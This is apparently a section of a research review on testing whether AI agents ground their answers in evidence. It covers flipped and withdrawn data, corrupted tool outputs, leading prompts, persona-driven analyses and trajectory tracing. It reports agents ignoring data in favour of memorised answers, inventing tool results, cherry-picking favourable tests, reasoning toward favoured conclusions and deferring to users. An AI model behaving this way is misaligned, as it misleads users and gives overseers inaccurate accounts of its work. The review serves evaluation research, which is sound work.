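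### What the graders rewarded

Zhang and Li used the same runs to test the graders. They kept the original answer key throughout, as a benchmark's owners would if they didn't know about the edits, and asked whether graders would still give more credit to agents that followed the evidence.

Their main measure is the flip AUC. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Pick at random one run that followed a flip, r⁺, and one that didn't, r⁻. If M is the grader's score, then:

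Flip AUC = Pr[M(r⁺) > M(r⁻)] + ½ Pr[M(r⁺) = M(r⁻)]

A value of 1 means the run that followed the evidence always scores higher, 0.5 means the grader doesn't distinguish the two groups, and 0 means the run that ignored the evidence always scores higher.

| Grader | Flip AUC | Average change in score after a withdrawal (scale 0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's official score | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 0.12 | 0.25 |
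| GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Opus, told to grade grounding | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to grade grounding | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The official score was almost certain to do badly because it compares answers with the old key. An agent that follows the flipped evidence gets zero, and one that ignores it gets full marks. The value is slightly above zero because some agents chose a third option, which also scores zero and counts as a tie.

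The result for the judges is more informative because they read a shortened trajectory along with the answer, so they could have noticed that the analysis contradicted the key. Their ratings agreed with the key about as consistently as the official score did. For one question about tooth decay, Zhang and Li removed all the cells from deep cavities. Agents in all three software setups wrote that these samples were missing, then named the gene in the key because of its known function. The Opus judge gave each of them 7 out of 10.

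The agents' own ratings separated the two groups better. Agents that followed a flip rated their answer as fully supported by the data in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that kept the key.

Zhang and Li tried three repairs:

- They told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. This raised the flip AUC to 0.83 and 0.73, and the tooth-decay answers fell to 3 out of 10. But the judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence was gone.
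- They added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude agents never chose it on the original data and chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal, which cut the credit they kept from 77% to 31%. It did little for flips, where the data do support an answer.
- For the synthetic problems, they checked whether an agent's answer changed in the same way as the true value, even if it was too inaccurate to pass.

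The third repair addresses the opposite mistake, in which a grader gives no credit to an agent that followed the evidence. One synthetic problem asks how much the strength of a DNA loop differs between cases and controls. The true difference is 2.40, and swapping the two groups makes it −2.40. Opus answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. Both answers were outside the permitted error, so Opus scored zero twice, as would an agent that hadn't noticed the swap. Across the four problems, 53% of the Claude agents' answers changed as they should have. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so inconsistent analysis probably explains many of the failures.

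### Should an agent believe altered data?

Agents sometimes have good reason to reject a flip. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, states the general rule with Bayes' theorem. When two hypotheses compete to explain some observations:

log(posterior odds) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(prior odds)

The likelihood ratio compares how well each hypothesis predicts the observations, and the prior odds are how much more plausible one was beforehand. Evidence overturns a familiar belief only if the likelihood ratio against it is greater than the prior odds in its favor. Suppose a biologist thinks that one data file in a thousand has mixed-up gene labels, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that PAX7 really marks endothelial cells. Both would produce the pattern in the flipped file, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A labelling mistake remains a thousand times more plausible,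 and the biologist should keep PECAM1 as the endothelial marker.

The hidden-name experiment doesn't resolve this objection. Replacing PECAM1 and PAX7 with codes prevents the agent from recalling the right answer, but it also removes any reason to suspect a mistake. With the names hidden, agents would follow more flips whether they had been ignoring the data or sensibly distrusting it.

Zhang and Li reply that agents were only slightly more willing to follow flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in how common certain cells are. Agents followed 67% of these flips, but the seven questions in this group include both of the questions that have a second defensible analysis. Of the other five questions, the Claude agents followed the flip in every run on four and in no run on the fifth, an average of 80%. The average is 58% for the eleven questions in which the flip altered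 gene activity. Plausibility may therefore matter more than Zhang and Li suggest, though five questions are too few to settle this. Their other reply, that most agents that kept the key never mentioned a conflict, is stronger.

The wording of the questions also matters. The tendon question asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells. Editing a file can't change what the original researchers did, so PECAM1 is still the correct answer to the question as written. It is wrong only if the agent understands that it should answer from the supplied file.

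In other situations, following altered evidence is clearly a mistake. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents factual questions and rewrote their search results to contain false answers. When the false answer was plausible, 14 models repeated it in 68% of cases on average, and in 56% of cases on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey named Albert II after reading altered pages. The models repeated made-up names and absurd numbers less often, in 37% of cases.

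Zhang and Li would count switching to the altered answer as a success, while Yang and colleagues count it as a failure. Their criteria differ because someone who asks what a dataset shows wants the answer to follow the dataset, while someone who asks about spaceflight wants the truth. A high rate of switching shows that the evidence affects the agent's answers, but an agent that believes everything it reads would switch every time.

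Chauhan avoids suspicion that the data file is faulty by generating observations from altered laws of physics, such as a force that weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The prompt uses neutral variable names, so the agent has no particular reason to expect ordinary gravity. Only 22 of the 60 planned trials have been graded, and only two of those used the familiar laws, so the experiment can't yet show whether knowing the familiar laws interferes with finding the altered ones. The agent did recover the altered gravity law in four of five trials. In one trial on air resistance, its own analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar law, with an exponent of 1, because that law was simpler.

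### Forced choices and narrow coverage

Multiple-choice questions create a problem for the withdrawal test. If exactly one of four options is correct and the data rule out three, choosing the fourth is a sound inference. In the hidden-name experiment, some agents checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. They couldn't have known anything about these genes from training, so their answers depended on the data. EGA gives them no credit unless they also flag the missing evidence.

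Dropping the withdrawal condition would fix this, but the score would still be far below the 95% accuracy. The Claude agents followed 61% of flips, so at most 61% of runs were both correct and followed the flip. Elimination also can't explain all of the credit kept after withdrawals. Three questions ask which cell type a certain gene is most active in. Deleting the gene removes all the measurements of it that could rule out a cell type, but the agents still kept 96% of the credit.

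Agents also act without evidence when they have the option to do nothing. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on tasks such as issuing refunds and updating records, where an agent should act only after confirming that certain conditions hold. In 43 tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. This lowered the share of runs in which the agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but three agents still acted in 47–53% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where these agents acted, they called the tool that should have returned the record, although some may have done so only after acting.

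It is hard to know how far Zhang and Li's results apply beyond their 18 questions. They had to build and check every edit by hand, and their method works only when a single statistic settles the question. Only 22 of the 193 questions in BAISBench meet that condition, and the method excludes conclusions that rest on several analyses or on judgement. The selected questions may also be unusually easy to answer from memory. Without data, the Claude agents answered 83% of the 18 correctly, while GPT-5 answered 53% of BAISBench questions correctly in *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbic, 2026). Some of that gap may exist because the Claude models are newer. If the selection of questions explains the rest, agents may depend on the data more often in the remainder of the benchmark. The estimates for the 18 questions are also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 80% for the share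 of flips that Opus followed.

### Corrupting what a tool returns

Editing files works when the evidence exists before the run. But some tools create their output on request, so the evaluator has to intervene during the run, as Yang and colleagues did with search results. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to audit models that answer questions about detailed photographs. The models see the whole photograph from the start and can call a tool that enlarges part of it.

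Replacing the enlarged crops in an old trajectory with useless ones and asking for the answer again is an unreliable test of whether the crops matter, because the trajectory still contains the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the real ones. If the model wrote "the glove is smooth and blue" after its first crop, that sentence still reveals what the crop showed. Deleting the reasoning and replaying only the tool calls removes this information, but then the model can't react to a bad crop by looking somewhere else.

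Wang and colleagues instead started each run from scratch. Whenever the model requested a crop, they returned one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. The model wrote its reasoning and chose its next call after seeing the substitute, so no information from the real crops could carry over.

Wang and colleagues tested six openly available models on five benchmarks. The table shows percent accuracy on one of them, V*. A run that made 12 tool calls without giving an answer counted as wrong, so for three models they added a condition that forced an answer at that point.

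| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |

DeepEyes made about one call per question, and its accuracy was the same whatever the tool returned. In one run, Wang and colleagues replaced the crop with random coloured dots, and DeepEyes still described the glove's "smooth, pliable texture". Thyme's result looks similar but is weaker evidence, because Thyme called the tool only about once in ten questions, so there were few tool outputs to corrupt.

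The large drops for the last three models show that the crops affected their answers, but not how much the real crops helped. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell 61 points with random crops but only 7 without the tool. Much of the 61-point loss came from runs in which the model detected that a crop was wrong, kept requesting new ones and ran out of calls. Even when forced to answer, it scored 11 points lower than with no tool, so the random crops did more harm than removing the evidence. Completely black crops lowered its accuracy by only 29 points. It sometimes identified the black image as a fault and went back to the original picture.

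To measure the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues stopped a run just after a tool call. They calculated how strongly the model preferred the correct option over the best wrong one, first with the real crop and then with a random one. If g is the difference between the two options' probabilities, the visual evidence gain is:

VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

The text so far and the tool call are identical in both cases, so any difference must come from the crop. For DeepEyes, a real crop raised the model's preference for the correct option by 0.41, and a random crop raised it by 0.36. The average gain from the real crop was therefore only 0.05, and 81% of calls had practically no effect. Most of the 0.41 increase apparently came from making the call, whatever the tool returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised the preference by 0.20 and a random one by almost nothing.

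Wang and colleagues then sorted the runs into four groups. In the first, the model never called the tool. In the second, it called the tool, but the crops made no difference or it was already almost certain of the correct option. In the third, the crops were informative, but the model kept calling the tool after the question was settled or until it ran out of calls. They call the fourth group calibrated, and it made up 8% of runs for DeepEyes, 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45% for Mini-o3. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated runs accounted for all 7 points of accuracy that the tool added.

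That last finding follows partly from the definitions. A run counts as calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer, which helps explain why accuracy improved most in those runs. The group in which crops made no difference also includes runs where the model was already confident and looked anyway. Some of those calls may have been genuine checks, like measuring PECAM1 after recalling what it does. Random crops can't distinguish a genuine check from a call whose result the model would have ignored, because they don't support a different answer that the model could switch to.

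## Does the answer change when only the prompt changes?

Zhang and Li's edits change the data E and leave the task x unchanged. An evaluator can instead keep the data fixed and change the wording of the question, the belief the user expresses, or the names of things. For the invented alert about j.marsh, one prompt could add "I'm fairly sure this is a false alarm" and another "I'm fairly sure someone has taken over the account". The logs are identical, so if the verdict differs more between the two prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt, the prompt must have caused the difference. It may have led the agent to run different queries or to read the same results differently.

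If the answer stays the same when only the prompt changes, the agent may be ignoring the logs as well as the prompt, so a good test changes both the prompt and the data.

### Leading statements and shuffled data

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, built such a test for agents that answer yes-or-no questions about a table of data. Their agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, analyses the table with code and answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They used eleven datasets from BLADE, a benchmark based on published studies, and made five changes that they thought an experienced analyst would ignore:

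- State a strong belief, before the question, that the answer is yes.
- State a strong belief that the answer is no.
- Replace the column names with generic ones such as "feature1".
- Shuffle the column names, leaving the values and the written descriptions alone.
- Add irrelevant columns.

Shuffling the names is a harsher change than the others, since an analyst who trusts the names may study the wrong columns.

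They ran the agent 20 times with each change, giving 100 answers per dataset. They then repeated all 100 runs after shuffling the values within each column independently. This destroys any relation between the columns, so these answers show what the agent concludes when there is no relation to find.

Two checks turn the answers into a verdict. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check measures how much the distribution of answers on the real data, f_real, overlaps with the distribution on the shuffled data, f_shuffled:

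OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the agent never gives similar answers to real data and noise, and an overlap of 1 means its answers to the two have the same distribution. An agent that repeats the user's belief or recalls a published finding would answer both versions alike, so its overlap would be near 1. Rewolinski and colleagues set the limit at 0.2.

| | Overlap below 0.2 | Overlap of 0.2 or more |
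|---|---|---|
| Average reliably above 50 | The "yes" is stable | The "yes" may not come from the data |
| Average not reliably above 50 | Some signal, but too little for a "yes" | No evidence for a "yes" |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. Six of them are below.

| Question | Average, real data | Average, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
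|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
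| Does children's reliance on social cues vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

A single run could produce a "yes" on any of the eleven datasets, including the six that failed a check. The agent sometimes gave a strong "yes" even on shuffled data. In one run on the question about affairs, its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which indicate no relation, but it still answered 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one.

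The label for the school question seems too harsh. The agent usually answered "no" on the shuffled data, so it did react to the real data. The overlap probably occurs because its answers on the real data were inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The checks also cannot confirm a negative answer, because a correct "no" on the real data looks much like the "no" that the agent should give to noise.

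The leading statements seem to have had little effect. In every dataset, the type of change explained less than 6% of the variance in the answers, and chance alone would produce about 4% with five groups of 20 runs. But on the school question, where the average answer was only 6 points above the midpoint, 6% would still allow a gap of up to 15 points between answers given after the "yes" and "no" statements. In a separate test with BLADE's own agent, such changes made the conclusions less predictable without pushing them in a consistent direction.

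### Analysts with opposite beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a much larger effect when they gave agents a detailed point of view. They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and wrote two opposed personas for each. On the immigration question, one persona believed that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other believed that it doesn't and may even increase support. They told both to analyse the same survey data rigorously.

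Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. Each persona had 20 agents. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 findings, and the results include only those.

On immigration, the two personas estimated how much welfare support changes for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. Their estimates differed by an average of 0.020, or 2 percentage points. Among 42 human teams who had analysed the same survey, the gap between opponents and supporters of immigration was 0.028. The personas also diverged on the other three questions, about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

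Miao and colleagues ran three controls on the immigration question:

- They reassigned the immigration figures at random among countries and years, breaking the link with welfare attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.008 but remained highly significant, so the personas could produce a disagreement from noise.
- They replaced the agent with Codex running GPT-5.4 and found a similar gap.
- They told every agent in advance which quantity to estimate. A similar gap remained, so it did not depend on the agents' freedom to define the question differently.

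The record of all 100 models shows that the personas' results were nearly identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and each agent's final choice widened the gap. For example, two agents got similar negative estimates from a simple model. The one opposed to immigration treated its estimate as a finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries explained the result and added controls. Either reaction is defensible on its own. But if the agents' beliefs had given them principled reasons to prefer certain methods, they could have used those methods from the start.

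Reading the final analysis would not reveal this. Human experts reviewed summaries of 40 findings without knowing that an AI had produced them, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31. Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reported result t₀ with the results T of many other acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 · min(Pr[T ≤ t₀], Pr[T ≥ t₀])

A small m means few acceptable analyses give a result as extreme as the reported one. The value of m depends on how the evaluator generates the other analyses, which here came from agents with opposed and neutral personas.

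Besides stating a belief, the prompts included the sentence "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective", and every round began with an instruction to recall that perspective. An agent that looked for results that fit its perspective may have been following instructions.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested the same hypothesis about immigration with a plainer prompt. The prompt told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. In 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, the average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

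The extra instructions in Miao and colleagues' prompts could explain the difference, but so could other differences between the two studies. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt instead of comparing two opposite beliefs, averaged all of an agent's models instead of taking the one it selected, and used newer models.

In another condition, the agents were told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported it in 18 runs, up from 2, although its estimates changed little. It often set no criterion for support in advance and then judged the mixed results favourably. Codex's support rose only from 3 runs to 5. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a similar contrast in nearly 5,000 runs. Calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. But the rate of "supported"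 verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents openly encouraged to search for support. Evaluators should therefore test the effect of a stated belief separately from the effect of a request to confirm it.

### The same numbers under different labels

A prompt that states no belief can still influence an agent, because a name alone may bring in what the model learned in training. Eddie Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical synthetic health records for 20,000 people and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The prompt and the data dictionary called the exposure either COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol use or "exposure X". The label "exposure X" hid what the exposure was, as Zhang and Li's codes hid gene names. Before the experiment, Yang measured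 each model's beliefs with 162 paired comparisons, and all four models ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

In these data, the exposure causes cancer. Adjusting for people's characteristics from before the exposure gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, meaning that the exposure nearly doubles the odds of the disease. Mistakenly adjusting for doctor visits and medication after the exposure hides much of the effect. Yang also built a version with no causal effect, in which the same mistake makes the exposure look harmful.

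The table shows how much more often the agents answered "yes" for alcohol than for vaccination, in percentage points, and how often they chose a model that made the mistake.

| Agent | Gap, real harm | Gap, no harm | Mistake, real harm (alcohol / vaccine) | Mistake, no harm (alcohol / vaccine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 24 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 44 | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
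| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 56 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The second version of the data helps to rule out an innocent explanation, that an agent might think later doctor visits call for different treatment in a vaccine study than in an alcohol study. If so, how it treats the visits in each study should not depend on the result. But GLM made the mistake more often for the vaccine than for alcohol when the mistake hid harm, and only for alcohol when the mistake made harm appear. Gemini shows the same reversal, though it seldom made the mistake. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to protect a favoured conclusion.

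Three of the agents also worked longer after fitting the correct model when its result contradicted their beliefs. This is weaker evidence, because a careful scientist also checks surprising results more thoroughly.

Gemini's large gap needs a different explanation, since it chose a flawed model in only 8% of the vaccine runs with real harm. Perhaps it usually answered "no" on the grounds that the association might not be causal. That objection is reasonable for real vaccines, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what these records show.

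The 1,800 runs in the main experiment also covered an election labelled as American or Venezuelan and an invasion labelled as China against Taiwan or Turkey against Cyprus. The agents' answers generally moved toward their beliefs there too, but by less. GLM's gap on the medical question fell from 88 points to 54 when Yang gave it clearer instructions, telling it to estimate the total causal effect and marking the later measurements as "post-exposure".

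### When a stated belief deserves weight

The main objection to these tests is that an analyst may have good reason to take the user's belief into account. Someone at j.marsh's company may know that the employee is travelling, which the logs do not show. Bayes' theorem shows how much such a belief should matter. Suppose that the agent starts undecided, that users in this position are right 80% of the time, and that their reasons are independent of the logs. The user's opinion then multiplies the odds by 4 in its favour. If the logs are 50 times likelier under one verdict than the other, the probability of a takeover should be:

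| Logs | User suspects a takeover | User suspects a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Favour a takeover 50 to 1 | 99.5% | 93% |
| Favour neither | 80% | 20% |
| Favour an untouched account 50 to 1 | 7% | 0.5% |

To tell whether an agent is weighing the user's opinion or repeating it, an evaluator can pair each opinion with logs that strongly support one answer, then with logs that strongly support the other. An agent that weighs the opinion properly will follow the logs, while one that repeats it will change its verdict whenever the opinion changes. If the logs are ambiguous, a changed verdict may be legitimate. But if the user has seen only those logs, counting the opinion as separate evidence counts them twice.

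A belief about the conclusion also gives no reason to report a different measurement. A prior may reasonably affect whether an analyst accepts that immigration reduces support for welfare, but it shouldn't decide which of 100 regressions becomes the main finding. The persona gap in Miao and colleagues' estimates is therefore harder to defend than a gap in verdicts would be, especially since part of it survived in the randomised data. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend evaluating estimates and verdicts separately. Yang's two versions of the data come closest to the design in the table, but they test beliefs the model already held rather than beliefs supplied by a user. Rewolinski and colleagues did supply beliefs, but they compared real data with noise, so they did not test whether an agent would resist a user when the data clearly contradicted the user's belief.

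Another approach changes who holds the belief. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked language models without tools to estimate probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If a model treats the opinion only as information, the last two prompts should have about the same effect, unless the user is likely to know more than the third party. The user's opinion had more effect on every model, adding between 0.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 1.16 (the smallest Llama model) to the log odds. Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model should have concluded from its own stated probabilities, but that calculation leaves out the opinion, so it cannot show how much weight the opinion deserved.

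In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to multiple-choice questions that models could otherwise answer correctly, and varied the record of accuracy that the prompt gave each claim's source. The models accepted a claim more often when that record was better, as they would if they treated claims as evidence. They deferred to the user about equally whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that they were not simply trying to please the user.

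Reducing this deference can also make a model less willing to accept good corrections. On a set of questions that included some the models had first got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a reliable source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it in 27% of cases and Sonnet in 98%. An evaluator who rewarded agents only for ignoring the user's opinion would still prefer Opus.

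## What can be learned from reading the trajectory?

Removing tools, editing data and rewording prompts all require new runs, but an evaluator may have only the trajectory of a finished run. Zhang and Li proved that one trajectory cannot establish dependence with certainty. The trajectory can still show which evidence the agent obtained and, in many cases, whether that evidence supports the agent's claims.

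### Tracing a claim to its origin

An evaluator can trace an answer in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that could each be true or false on their own.
2. Set aside the claims whose content was already in the prompt, whether the agent copied or reworded them.
3. Find where each remaining claim first appears, either in an observation or in the agent's own text.
4. Check that the agent's observations support the claim.
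5. Check that the supporting observation is not an echo, which only returns what the agent typed into the tool.

Report A from the invented alert is quick to trace because its author made no tool calls. Step 2 removes A1 and A2, and no observation supports the other three claims, including A4, which cites the sign-in log.

For Report B, suppose the agent first wrote that the email had probably tricked j.marsh into giving away a password, and then requested the account's sign-ins for the past 90 days and its audit log for 3 March.

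| Claim | First appears in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1: the email arrived at 09:14 | The prompt | Set aside |
| B2: a sign-in at 09:31 from a new address | The sign-in log | Supported, because the query covered all 90 days |
| B3: a new rule forwards all mail outside | The audit log | Supported |
| B4: an attacker has taken over the account | The report, after both queries | Well supported, though j.marsh could have made both changes while travelling |
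| B5: the attacker got the password through the email | The agent's text, before any query | Unsupported |

B5 began as a hypothesis and ended up in the report as a finding, although neither query tested it.

Matching words is not enough for this procedure. B4 uses almost the same words as the prompt, but it is not restatement because it answers the prompt's question of whether an attacker had taken over the account. Word matching can also miss the support for derived claims. If Report B had included the claim that the sign-in came 17 minutes after the email, a text search would not find "17 minutes" in the observations, even though the claim follows from the times in the alert and the log.

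Step 5 is necessary because a tool can return text that the agent wrote earlier. Suppose the agent had opened a case called "Account takeover, j.marsh" in the company's ticket system, then searched the system and got that title back. The claim that "the ticket system lists an account takeover" would match a real observation, but that observation would contain only the agent's own words. If the agent had copied the title from the alert, a restatement of the alert would look like a finding. The evaluator can catch this by searching the agent's earlier tool inputs for the content of the claim.

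Some observations share no words with the input but still result from it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can test a connection to a cloud service on the wrong port. The connection does fail, and the agent may then report the failure as a symptom of the fault it is investigating. To catch this, an evaluator has to check where the port number came from. The same check applies to a research agent's search queries.

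Simulated tools carry a similar risk. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on workplace tasks with tools simulated by a language model. The simulator received the agent's inputs and the conversation so far, and was instructed to make up plausible values where information was missing. If the agent looked up an employee who did not exist, the simulator could return a convincing record. A judge then rated how well tool outputs supported the agent's claims, and the average score was 3.7 out of 5. A detail the agent had invented could therefore count as grounded if the simulator repeated it.

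### Skipped tools and ignored results

Tracing is easier when the tool returns something the model is unlikely to guess. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that require a lookup, and in each one the tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, it might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. An agent that answers $247.83 almost certainly got the number from the tool. Another 250 tasks are general questions that need no tool.

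Each run on the 750 lookup tasks gets one of four labels:

- **Clean use:** the agent called the right tool and reported the result faithfully.
- **Tool-skip:** the agent made no valid call that the software executed.
- **Result-ignore:** the agent called the tool, but its answer does not reflect the result.
- **Output-fabrication:** the agent called the tool, but its answer adds invented details, such as figures or dates, that the tool did not return.

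A set of fixed rules and two judge models each label every run, and the majority decides. The rules check whether the log contains an executed call, whether the answer contains the expected value and whether it adds unsupported details. The rules can wrongly fail an answer that gives the right value in a different format. The judges have instructions to accept such answers. The two judges together overruled the rules in 8.4% of cases.

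The table gives results for seven of the 19 models, in percent. The last column shows how often each model called a tool on the 250 questions that needed none.

| Model | Clean use | Tool-skip | Result-ignore | Output-fabrication | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
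| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the most common failure was skipping the tool. Agents that did call it usually reported the result, even though it contradicted what they probably remembered. Zhang and Li's agents followed only 61% of flips. Two differences could explain this gap. Soni's agents only had to repeat a value, while Zhang and Li's had to analyse a dataset. In the finance prompt, Soni also tells the agent to treat the tool's value as the truth even if it contradicts memory, and calls this the most important rule. Agents without such an instruction might ignore the tool's result more often.

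Agents may fabricate more often than the low fabrication rates suggest, because the label applies only to runs with an executed call. Two models that Soni left out of the main ranking made no valid calls on the lookup tasks, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. These answers contain the same kind of false claim as A4, but Soni classifies them as skipped tools. One of the two models may have made calls that the software failed to recognise.

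The Llama models called tools on most of the questions that didn't require them. For such a model, a tool call in the trajectory is weak evidence that the agent was looking for information it needed.

The three raters agreed fairly well overall, at 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.78 for skipped tools but only 0.53 for ignored results. It is easier to see whether an agent called a tool than whether it used the result. Soni compared the raters only with one another, so these figures do not measure how often a human would agree with them.

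### Correct diagnoses with missing evidence

Each of Soni's tasks needs only one lookup, but many investigations need several pieces of evidence. Cloud-OpsBench tests how well agents diagnose faults in two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket system, running on the cloud platform Kubernetes. Wang and colleagues caused 754 faults in live systems and recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned for each. The agent receives a description of the symptoms and lists of the possible components and fault types. It queries the recorded outputs, then names the faulty component and the fault type.

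For each fault, annotators defined milestones, which are facts that the investigation should establish, and listed the tool outputs that would establish them. A logical formula gives the combinations that are sufficient. For example, a Kubernetes service forwards requests to programs that carry a certain label, and requests fail if no program has it. The formula for one such mismatch is:

M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

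Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". M₁ is the fact that the service has no programs to forward requests to. M₂ is the label the service looks for, and M₃ is the label the programs have. M₄ is a configuration file that shows both labels, so an agent that reads it doesn't need M₂ or M₃ separately.

The evidence closure rate is the share of runs that satisfy the whole formula. Milestone coverage gives partial credit by averaging the scores of parts joined by "and" and taking the highest score among parts joined by "or".

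In one case, the shop's shipping service was looking for programs labelled "shipping_service", but the programs had the label "shippingservice". The agent saw that the service had found no programs and which label it was looking for. It correctly diagnosed a mismatch without ever checking the programs' own label. Its coverage was:

½ × [1 + max(0, ½ × (1 + 0))] = 0.75

The run did not confirm the cause of the failure. The stray underscore is good evidence for the agent's diagnosis, but the agent had not ruled out other reasons why a service might find no programs, such as nobody having started any.

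The agent had less evidence for another correct diagnosis. Alerts showed that the shop's product catalogue had slowed from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent blamed an artificial delay in the code. The agent never opened the code, which did contain a three-second pause. The prompt listed artificial delay as a fault type, so the agent could have picked it from there.

The results for two of the eleven models, in percent of cases, show that accuracy and closure can diverge in either direction:

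| | GPT-5, shop | GPT-5, tickets | Qwen3-14B, shop | Qwen3-14B, tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 68 | 68 | 42 | 25 |
| Evidence closure | 39 | 40 | 55 | 39 |
| Correct, but evidence incomplete | 33.1 | 29.4 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Wrong, but evidence complete | 3.9 | 1.5 | 21.7 | 18.1 |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses in the shop lacked complete evidence. In about a fifth of cases, Qwen3-14B gathered all the evidence it needed and still gave the wrong answer.

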